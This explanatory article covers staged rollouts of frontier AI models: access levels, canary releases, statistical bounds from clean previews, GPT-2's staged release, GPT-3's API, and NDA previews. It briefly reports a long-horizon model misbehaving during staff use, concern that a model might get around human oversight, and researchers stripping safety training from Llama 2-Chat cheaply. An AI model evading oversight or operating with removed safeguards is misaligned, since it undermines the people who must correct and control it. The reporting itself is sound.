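# Staged rollouts of frontier AI models: early access, launch-day failures and how developers report them

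## What a staged rollout is and what it can show

In a staged rollout, a developer first opens a new AI model to a small group, usually its own staff, and then widens access over days or months. The practice is common for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly run these models on their own servers. Users send requests through an app or, from their own software, through an application programming interface (API), and never get a copy of the model. Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can choose who gets a reply, how many replies they get, and which version of the model produces them.

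Software companies ran beta tests and phased launches long before language models existed. AI developers have the additional problem that nobody can list beforehand everything a model will do, because they train it on data instead of writing its behavior line by line. Users will also ask it for things no tester thought of. A staged rollout lets the developer learn from a few users before the rest get access.

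### From staff to the public

A newly trained model's first regular users are usually the developer's own employees, who use it for code and research while the company monitors it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three phases. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends) and monitors it closely. During external deployment, it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale.

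Staff use can reveal problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved during limited employee use in ways the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. Staff access also carries risks, because the model may be working inside the company's systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore extends the company's risk assessment to some internal deployments, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

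Outside testers come next, or at the same time. Some are "red teams", people who try to make the model fail. Others are research groups with an interest in a particular danger. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four such groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Because these testers look for failures, their results can show what a model is capable of doing under pressure, but are little guide to how often it will do so in ordinary work.

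The model is first used for ordinary work in the private preview, when selected outside users, mostly companies, try it before release. They usually do this under contract, and often under a non-disclosure agreement. A bank might run the model on its own documents, or a software firm might build it into a product. Next comes a limited release, when the public knows about the model but only some people can use it, perhaps the subscribers who pay most or those at the front of a waiting list. The last step is general availability, when any eligible customer can use the model under ordinary terms.

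Developers often merge or skip steps, and some models never reach the last one.

### What a developer can hold back

A developer can gradually increase the level of access to a model as well as the number of users. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. It treats gating, the selection of who gets access, as a separate choice from the technical means of access. For example, a developer can host a model for everyone or offer a download to a few vetted laboratories.

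Developers can also stage access to individual capabilities. Under such a scheme, called a trusted access program, the same model might refuse to write code that exploits a security flaw for a member of the public but write it for a vetted security team. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the debate over "open" and "closed" models conflates the decision about how capable a system may become with the decision about who may obtain a given capability. They would have public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, make the second decision, which developers mostly make at present.

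A developer can also stage a rollout with rate limits, which cap how much each user can use the model in a given period. The developer can raise these limits week by week without admitting new users.

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, describe a sequence in which a developer first offers the model through an API, studies what it can do, and publishes the weights only if confident that the systemic risk is minimal. A developer can also stage a release by model size, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released GPT-2 in four successively larger versions.

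### Four reasons for going slowly

Developers' safety policies explain one reason for staged rollouts, the fear of misuse, more fully than any other. A sufficiently capable model could help someone break into computer networks or make a dangerous substance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, commits it not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must have safeguards in place during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied that threshold for the first time, to GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity skills. Restricting access gives a developer time to build these safeguards. However, Gipiškis and colleagues object that if a rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can use that one instead. Caution by a single developer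 therefore helps most when its model is well ahead of the others.

The developer may also be unsure how the model behaves. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model can therefore pass every test and still fail regularly in use.

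A third reason is limited computing capacity. Every reply takes time on specialized chips, so a developer that admits everyone on the first day may slow the service for all its customers or bring it down. Waiting lists and rate limits spread out the demand. Performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, so a small preview gives little warning of them.

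Finally, early access has commercial value. A favored customer gets weeks to build a product before its competitors can. The developer gets feedback and a satisfied client to present at the launch. If the preview is secret, the developer's rivals also learn about the model later.

A developer that says a model will "roll out gradually" could be acting for any of the four reasons, because the same restriction can serve each of them. Solaiman lists rate limits among safety controls, for example, but they are also the most obvious way to ration scarce chips. Solaiman found that developers may withhold the components needed to copy a model because of concerns about competition, intellectual property and misuse, and an outsider sees only that the components are missing. Developers also have an incentive to cite the reason that reflects best on them, such as safety rather than a shortage of hardware.

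The terms of the restriction give some clues to the developer's motives. Identity checks suggest concern about misuse, while priority for the highest-paying subscribers suggests limited capacity or a wish for revenue. A random selection of users suggests that the developer wants to measure something. The most informative detail would be the condition for moving to the next stage, such as a finished safeguard, a failure rate below some figure, or the arrival of new servers. Without it, readers can usually only guess, and the developer may have several motives.

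### Canary releases and rollbacks

Engineers have a well-developed method for finding faults called a canary release, named after the birds that miners carried underground to detect gas. The operator sends a small share of live traffic, the canary, to the new version and leaves the rest, the control, on the old one. If the canary does noticeably worse, the operator restores the previous version, which is called a rollback. Otherwise, the operator increases the new version's share of traffic.

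Google gives the example of a web service whose new version fails on 20% of requests. Releasing it to everyone makes 20% of all requests fail, while releasing it to 5% of traffic makes only 1% fail (5% × 20%). The damage falls in proportion to the exposure, even if the engineers take just as long to find the fault. But the errors are then barely visible in the overall graph, so the engineers have to count failures separately for each version. They also need a canary that is large enough, lasts long enough and handles a representative mix of requests. Google warns against the simpler method of replacing the whole service and comparing results before and after, because anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the difference.

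The method has a good record in conventional software. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Computers can recognize most of the faults behind that estimate; a failing web server, for example, returns an error code. But when a language model invents a legal citation in a fluent paragraph, the server records a success. A canary release of a model will therefore catch crashes and slow replies easily, but it will catch bad answers only if the developer has some way of grading them.

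A canary release ideally gives the new model to a random slice of the public and keeps a control group. In a private preview, the developer picks the users, who know they have something new, and there may be no comparable group still using the old model. These differences affect what each can show.

Rollbacks work because the developer runs the only copies. Toh and Jain list what the operator of a hosted model can do after release: monitor use, throttle it, revoke access, patch the safeguards and retire the model altogether. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this to the copies people download. It can replace its own file with a corrected version, but nobody has to switch. Users can also alter their copies. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for less than $200 of computing.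 A leak has the same effect as a deliberate release. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

Even with a hosted model, a rollback only stops further failures. It can't recall an email the model has sent or undo the effects of advice someone has followed.

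### What a clean preview can rule out

A preview that ends with no reported failures leaves open the question of how safe the model is. Surgeons face the same question when a new operation has gone well in every patient so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to learn a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients suffers the event, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

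The derivation is short. Let p be the probability that a session with the model fails, the same for every session and independent of what happens in the others. One session passes with probability 1 − p, so n sessions all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would occur only one time in twenty:

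(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This slightly overestimates p, which is the cautious direction. For 30 sessions it gives 10%, while the exact answer is 9.5%.

In a large private preview, 50 organizations might each run 200 sessions a day for 14 days, for a total of 140,000 sessions. If none fails, the rule gives 3/140,000, so the preview rules out failure rates above about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a public release with 100 million sessions a day would still have about 2,100 failures daily.

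A preview of this size will usually miss rarer failures. If the true rate is one in a million sessions, the preview has about an 87% chance of ending without one, and the failure would then occur 100 times a day after public release. To rule out even one failure a day at that scale, the developer would need 300 million sessions without a failure, which would take the fifty organizations 82 years. A canary release would reach that number much faster, since 1% of the public's traffic is a million sessions a day, seven times what the whole preview produced.

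The figure of 2,100 is an upper bound, not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, caution that a 95% bound chosen to be conservative can backfire when used in further predictions or decisions. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the rate and updates it on the data. The choice of prior matters a lot when the data contain no failures. If all rates from 0 to 1 are considered equally likely beforehand, the expected number of failures in the example is about 710 a day. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, gives half that. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on real knowledge instead. For an AI model, the natural candidate is its predecessor's failure rate, but no such figure exists for a kind of failure that the predecessor never showed.

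These calculations are a best case. One reason is that they treat sessions as independent, which real sessions are not. An organization that uses the model to summarize insurance claims will send it thousands of similar requests, and if the first hundred go well, the next thousand add little information. In the extreme case, where each organization has one task and the model either handles that task or does not, the preview contains 50 observations rather than 140,000. The bound is then 3/50, or 6% of tasks. Milder overlap also weakens the bound. To account for it, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations in each group (here 2,800) and r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.01, the 140,000 sessions are equivalent to roughly 4,800 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 1,600.

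Preview users also differ from the public. Most are professionals who could lose a contract, and few of them will try to trick the model into explaining how to make chlorine gas. Members of the public will try, and they share the tricks that work. Jones and colleagues found that even queries a model nearly always refuses can have a small probability of producing the harmful answer, so repeated attempts can succeed. To forecast this risk from a small test, they estimated each query's probability of success, rather than recording only whether it succeeded, and extrapolated from the ten highest values to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. This helps with the problem of scale but not with the difference in users, because the method assumes that test queries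 and public queries come from the same source.

The size of that difference remains uncertain. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then compared the rate of misbehavior in those replies with the model's rate after release. For GPT-5.4, the change in what users asked between one model and the next accounted for errors of at most about 2.5-fold; larger errors came from imperfections in the simulation. This suggests that the public's habits change fairly slowly. But the study excluded business accounts, API traffic and OpenAI's own employees, the kinds of users who take part in previews, so it cannot show how well fifty invited companies represent everyone else.

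The last difficulty is that the record includes only failures that users notice and report. If preview users report one failure in ten, a clean record puts an upper bound of 1 in 47,000 on the rate of reported failures and 1 in 4,700 on the rate of all failures, or about 21,000 failures a day in the example. The share reported may be lower for invented sources, because users may not look them up.

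Williams and colleagues allowed for this problem in their own audit. They examined about 700,000 sampled items of ChatGPT traffic from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release and found no new type of misbehavior. The rule of three would give a bound of 1 in 233,000. They claimed only 1 in 35,000, because they assumed that their automated audit would reliably spot a new problem only after it had appeared ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new problems at once. Their audit therefore supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the imaginary preview, despite having five times as many observations. The assumption about ten appearances is itself based on only one earlier behavior that the audit would have caught.

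OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the rarest failure that its simulations can detect at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The company acknowledges that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. At 100 million conversations a day, that failure would occur about ten times daily. OpenAI still relies on red teams and targeted tests for dangers that rare.

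## GPT-2 and access by waiting list, 2019–2022

OpenAI first staged the release of a language model in 2019, with GPT-2. People downloaded the model and ran it on their own computers, so the company could not see what they did with it.

GPT-2 can continue a passage for several paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. For the time being, it published only a much smaller version.

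| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of OpenAI's report, a summary contract for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector, the updated report |

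(OpenAI at first counted the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older accounts use those figures.)

The four steps in the table were less planned than they look. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions with selected researchers at four institutions. These vetted outsiders had the strongest model before the public did, as others would in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's news stories, and the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could recognize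 the model's output after further training. The standard contract required partners to report to OpenAI every four weeks and to submit manuscripts to it 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

Cornell's first surveys used stories that a person had picked from the model's output. In one group of readers, 72% judged these stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In August, OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version and wrote in the same post that results like these had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

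Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain then ran a larger test without hand-picking the stories. They describe it in an appendix to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions of GPT-2, each from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

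The full model scored 0.19 points higher than the previous release, which was not a statistically significant difference, and OpenAI gave the small increase as a reason to release the full model. This supports the decision less than it seems to, because Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers, and the full model's best stories already scored higher than the smaller version's best. They also surveyed readers for one version after another instead of assigning them at random. OpenAI compared each size with the one already public, so every step could look small even though the score rose by 0.84 points from the May release to the November release.

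In a test where half the texts were written by humans, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, OpenAI's simple detector classified 88% of texts correctly for the smallest GPT-2 model but only 74% for the largest. It did better when GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates. A stronger detector, released in November, reached about 95% on the largest model. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

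The standard was so strict because most text online was written by people. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so 84% of the flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about 9% are.

An abuser could make detection harder still by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on chosen texts. OpenAI also tested a detector that used the original GPT-2 to rate how probable each text was. It was right 83% to 85% of the time on the unmodified model's output, but only 76% of the time when OpenAI had fine-tuned the generating model on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury team fine-tuned one copy each on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings, and each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary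 of its sources. GROVER, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, then flagged only a small share of their output as machine-written. It almost never flagged human text, however, so even a few flags against one network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. Most of them seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to the media attention that followed the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that this kind of monitoring could miss sophisticated criminals and governments, several of which had experimented with GPT-2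 or similar models.

### The dispute over waiting

The day after OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that researchers in language processing had reacted mostly negatively. Some said the model was nothing special and thought OpenAI had withheld it to generate media hype. OpenAI made the reaction worse by giving a few news outlets access to a demonstration version while researchers got only the small model.

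Hugh Zhang of Stanford University also objected on principle. Researchers normally published their models so that others could check and extend the work, and he asked OpenAI to do the same in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Dynamically Typed's *#8*, a newsletter that backed Zhang, argued that open release would lead to art projects and stunts that would show many more people what the technology could do. On this view, secrecy left the model to states and organizations able to build their own. GROVER's developers made a related argument that defenders need large text generators to build good detectors.

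Others defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded to comparisons with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

OpenAI conceded from the start that other researchers could reproduce its results. It claimed only that withholding the model would initially limit how many organizations did so and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

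By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters. Two researchers at Brown University published their own version, partly to show that it was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish another but changed his mind after talking to researchers. *Addendum*, a post that appears to be Leahy's, describes a replica with nearly the same technical details as GPT-2 but significantly worse performance. But by November other developers had released larger models than GPT-2, so the last few months of waiting can have done little to prevent people from getting the technology. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

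It is harder to say whether the earlier months of delay helped. The low observed misuse could mean that the delay worked, that the model was too weak to be worth misusing, that the people interested in misusing it lacked the skill, or that the misuse happened out of sight. Separating these explanations would require a comparable model released all at once and a way to count misuse of both. OpenAI could not even apply the rule of three, which requires the number of trials, because nobody knew how often people ran the downloaded models.

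Later events suggest that the full model was not very dangerous. Jack Clark, one of the people behind the release, wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did occur, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and once simple interfaces had made them easy to use. OpenAI had not listed what was probably the most disruptive use, low-grade content written to make money. If Clark is right, the delay prevented little harm. It may still have been a sensible precaution, since OpenAI did not know this in February 2019 and the drawback was that most researchers had to use smaller models for nine months.

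Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 provoked people into building equivalents to prove OpenAI wrong. GROVER is one of the examples, but its developers also released their model in steps, and Solaiman and colleagues count this as a sign that OpenAI's caution was spreading. Nobody can tell how many of these models would have appeared anyway. The falling cost of training is a stronger argument against relying on secrecy for long. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later, rounding both figures up generously.

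In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI presented GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AI to advance in sudden leaps. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, accused it of rewriting history, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage said that the gradual release had nothing to do with sudden leaps and that many security experts had been grateful for it. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because a company that needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it slows down will usually keep releasing models.

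The nine months were more clearly useful as research than as protection. They produced the credibility surveys, the extremist fine-tuning experiments and a public collection of sample outputs for building detectors. Most of this came from giving partners access or publishing the model's outputs, which OpenAI could have done without releasing any intermediate-sized model. The public stages added a chance to see how people outside the research groups used the smaller models, but OpenAI could see little of that use.

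### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI chose a different method for GPT-3, the much more capable successor to GPT-2. On June 11, 2020, it opened a private beta of an API and kept the weights on its own servers. OpenAI (2020) said that selling access would help pay for its research, that the models were too large and expensive for most organizations to run, and that the company could respond to misuse more easily through an API. The beta was free for the first two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

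Developers needed one approval to experiment with the API and a second to offer a product to the public. For the first, they filled out a form about their background and their reasons for wanting access. OpenAI admitted them in batches from a waiting list that, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, grew to tens of thousands of people. For the second, OpenAI asked who the users would be, how risky and open-ended the product was, and what the developer would do about misuse. A tool that produces unlimited text on any subject is easier to use for spam than one that writes short summaries for a human editor.

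Use of GPT-3 grew quickly despite the waiting list. OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that after nine months, more than 300 applications were using the model and it was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day.

On November 18, 2021, after 17 months, OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries, though it continued to review finished applications. OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) also read the change as a sign that the company thought it could monitor the model well enough. OpenAI published no failure rate or other figure that triggered the decision, so outsiders could not check whether safety, spare computing capacity or the wish for customers determined the date.

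Hosting GPT-3 let OpenAI see misuse that it could not have seen with GPT-2. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had worried most about political disinformation, but it also encountered spam for dubious medical products and users who role-played racist fantasies. It had capped the length of GPT-3's replies because past propagandists wrote long articles, but a trial with a few customers showed that the cap had little effect on violations.

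These are the company's own findings, and they cover only the misuse it caught. It did not say how many attempts it missed or how many users were behind the hundreds it caught. It admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse that it had no clear policy for.

### Structured access and the release scale

The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access, in which people use a model through an interface that the developer controls, and the developer can monitor their use and revoke their access. A developer can undo the steps of a hosted rollout, whereas each stage of GPT-2's release was irreversible. OpenAI could admit a thousand developers and, if it found a problem, remove the ones responsible. OpenAI (2024) described a later example, in which it worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers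 had possessed the weights, they could have kept running the models on their own hardware.

The drawback is that the developer also decides who may study the model. By September 2020 OpenAI's program for academics had tens of thousands of applicants, but the company was starting with a very limited number and giving priority to work on fairness and representation. Researchers with other questions had to wait, including any whose findings might have embarrassed OpenAI. The API does not hide everything, though, and outsiders used it with a testing tool from EleutherAI, a research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models.

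Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's GPT-2 report and later moved to the AI company Hugging Face, placed both releases on the six-level scale from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples from Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney |
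| API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | GPT-2 after its full release |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Releasing a model more openly makes outside research and audits easier and spreads power beyond a few rich companies, but it weakens the developer's control over misuse. Solaiman found that closed and restricted language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters still tended to be open, while the most powerful ones tended to be closed, especially those from large companies.

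The second level, gradual release, fits awkwardly with the others because it describes a change over time, while they describe what someone can do with a model on a given day. GPT-2 sits next to "fully closed" although anyone could download its smallest version from the first day. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 was also released gradually, moving from hosted use to an API after seven months. A rollout is better described by where it starts on the scale, where it is supposed to end, and whether the developer can still reverse it.

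### The Stable Diffusion leak

Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in 2022, 12 days into its hosted release. Stability AI could still change its own service, but it could no longer delay releasing the weights or decide whether to release them based on what it learned from the first users.

Twelve days is very little time to study a model's social effects. GPT-2's stages lasted roughly three months each, and Solaiman estimates that substantial research on these effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. Even a carefully scheduled rollout therefore depends on the developer keeping the weights secure throughout.

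Preventing a model's weights from leaking becomes harder as more outsiders receive a copy. OpenAI recognized this problem during the release of GPT-2 and gave some partners only a secure interface for generating text from the larger versions. If each recipient of the weights has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 4% with four recipients and 87% with two hundred. A developer can give two hundred companies access through an API without giving any of them a copy.

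## Private previews for companies under non-disclosure agreements, 2022–2026

A developer can give a company a private preview of a hosted model just by changing a setting on the company's account. GPT-4 is the first full example. Selected companies spent months building products on it before OpenAI announced it.

### How a company gets in

The developer usually approaches companies first. It tends to invite big customers, companies with hard problems to try the model on, and companies whose products will look good in a demonstration. Once a company signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), the developer gives its account access to the model, often under a codename so that a leaked screenshot reveals little. The company's engineers try the model on tasks they already give to an older one and send feedback through a shared chat channel or regular calls. The developer may replace the model several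 times during the preview, so feedback from the first week can be out of date by the third.

As the release approaches, the developer asks satisfied customers for a statement to print in its launch post and briefs reporters under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, reported that OpenAI had sent VentureBeat its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in advance and held a closed press briefing on September 3, the day of the release. Franzen's article appeared twelve seconds after 11 a.m. Pacific time. Reporters on such a schedule can write up the developer's claims but have little time to test them.

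### Standard preview terms

The NDA for a particular model is usually itself confidential. But many businesses use these models through the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which publish standard terms for previews. Those terms change often, and a signed contract can override them, but the versions from around 2024 give a fair idea of what preview customers agree to.

Customers get almost no guarantees. Google provided previews "as is", could change or withdraw them without notice, and made no promise about uptime. It also capped its liability at $25,000 or the contract's usual limit, whichever was lower. Microsoft excluded previews from its warranty and from its service level agreements, which promise a minimum uptime and partial refunds if the company misses it. It also reserved the right never to release the product. A company that puts a preview model into a live product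 therefore bears nearly all the risk of an outage.

Amazon required customers to keep its nonpublic information secret during the contract and for five years afterwards. It also claimed ownership of what preview customers observed about a service's performance and let them use those observations only for their own evaluation, so a customer who measured a preview model's error rate could not publish it. For released services, Amazon let customers publish benchmarks if they disclosed enough information for others to repeat the tests and let Amazon benchmark their products in return.

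Microsoft warned that its previews might have weaker privacy and security measures and told customers not to put personal data into them unless it had said otherwise. Google, however, allowed personal data in its generative AI previews under its usual data-processing terms. The main technical argument for previews is that companies test the model on realistic work, but a hospital that follows Microsoft's advice will use invented or anonymized records. It may then miss failures caused by the abbreviations and contradictions in real records.

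### GPT-4's seven months in private

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. In between, it refined the model, tested it for safety and worked secretly with customers. By release day, the language-learning company Duolingo had built a conversation partner and a tool that explains a learner's mistakes. Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, had an AI tutor ready to pilot. Morgan Stanley was testing a system that answered its financial advisers' questions using the bank's own research. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, was using GPT-4 to describe images, an ability OpenAI at first gave to no other company.

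The payments company Stripe asked 100 employees to suggest uses for the model, collected about 50 ideas and chose 15 as strong candidates. Few AI developers could have identified these uses themselves, because they don't know enough about fraud on payment forums or the questions merchants send to customer support. The preview also gave Stripe time to discard the rest of the ideas before promising any of them to customers.

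The companies outside the preview started later as a result. On release day OpenAI put other software developers on a waiting list for GPT-4's API, and it did not open the API to all its paying customers until July 2023. A competitor of Duolingo's might have begun work months after Duolingo had finished its first features. OpenAI was in effect choosing which companies in several industries would be the first to have a new kind of product. No rule obliged it to treat competitors alike, and someone has to go first in any staged rollout, but OpenAI published no criteria for its choice.

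Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, went further than the other companies by giving its own users access to an unreleased model. It opened a preview of a new Bing on February 7, 2023, and described the underlying model only as a next-generation system from OpenAI, more powerful than ChatGPT. On March 14 it confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. Users who encountered Bing's erratic behavior during that time were testing GPT-4 without knowing it, and the public could not treat that behavior as evidence about GPT-4 until the model was on sale.

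OpenAI's launch post described the partners' products but left out how many companies had tried GPT-4, how many had dropped it, and what faults they had found. The faults OpenAI did publish, in the model's system card, came from its own tests and from more than 50 outside experts it had asked to look for dangers.

### Customer statements for GPT-6 Astra

The launch of GPT-6 Astra three and a half years later followed the same pattern. OpenAI published a statement from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, which was adding Astra to Devin on launch day. Cognition reported state-of-the-art results on its internal testing benchmark, along with clearer reports and easier-to-follow videos. Cognition must have had the model before the public did, but OpenAI did not say how long the preview lasted.

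Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a private benchmark. Cognition also sells a product built on the model, so it benefits if people think the model is good. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reproduced a statement from Datacurve's chief executive that is easier to check because it includes the name of a benchmark, DeepSWE v1.1, and a score, 74%.

OpenAI's own staff had used Astra for weeks before the launch. OpenAI reported that its engineers had used the model to find a memory-allocation problem that slowed its coding tool in a test environment. Their fix made replies 25 times faster but raised peak memory use by about 30%. This account is more informative than most of the customers' praise because it includes a drawback, though it is still a success that OpenAI chose to describe.

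The developer chooses how many such statements to print. If 50 companies try a model and each has a 20% chance of finding it clearly better than the old one, about ten will be pleased on average, and there is a 95% chance that at least six will be. The developer can then fill a page with six favorable statements, as OpenAI did in one part of its post about Astra, and the page would look the same if 45 companies had been pleased. Readers would need to know how many companies took part and what the others thought. The unhappy companies could tell them, but they have signed NDAs and may want an invitation to the next preview.

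Astra's customers may still have been right about it. Their statements are evidence that the model performed well on some real work before its release, but almost no evidence of how often it failed.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers can select favorable results from anonymous members of the public as well as from companies under contract. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, receive replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a ranking that developers often cite at launch. LMArena also lets developers submit unreleased models under codenames.

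*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used this option, drawing on data from 2 million of these contests, or "battles", covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the hidden models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested all 27 in March, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Another 16 Meta variants were on the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Models sometimes misstate who made them, so the exact counts are less certain than the large difference between companies.

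The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses against others. On its scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. A model's score combines its real strength with luck, because it depends on a limited number of votes. If a developer enters N variants and publishes only the highest score, the expected value of that score is greater than the expected value of a single entry:

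E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Here β̂ₖ is the estimated strength of variant k. The inequality holds even if all the variants are identical, as long as N is at least 2 and the estimates contain some random error.

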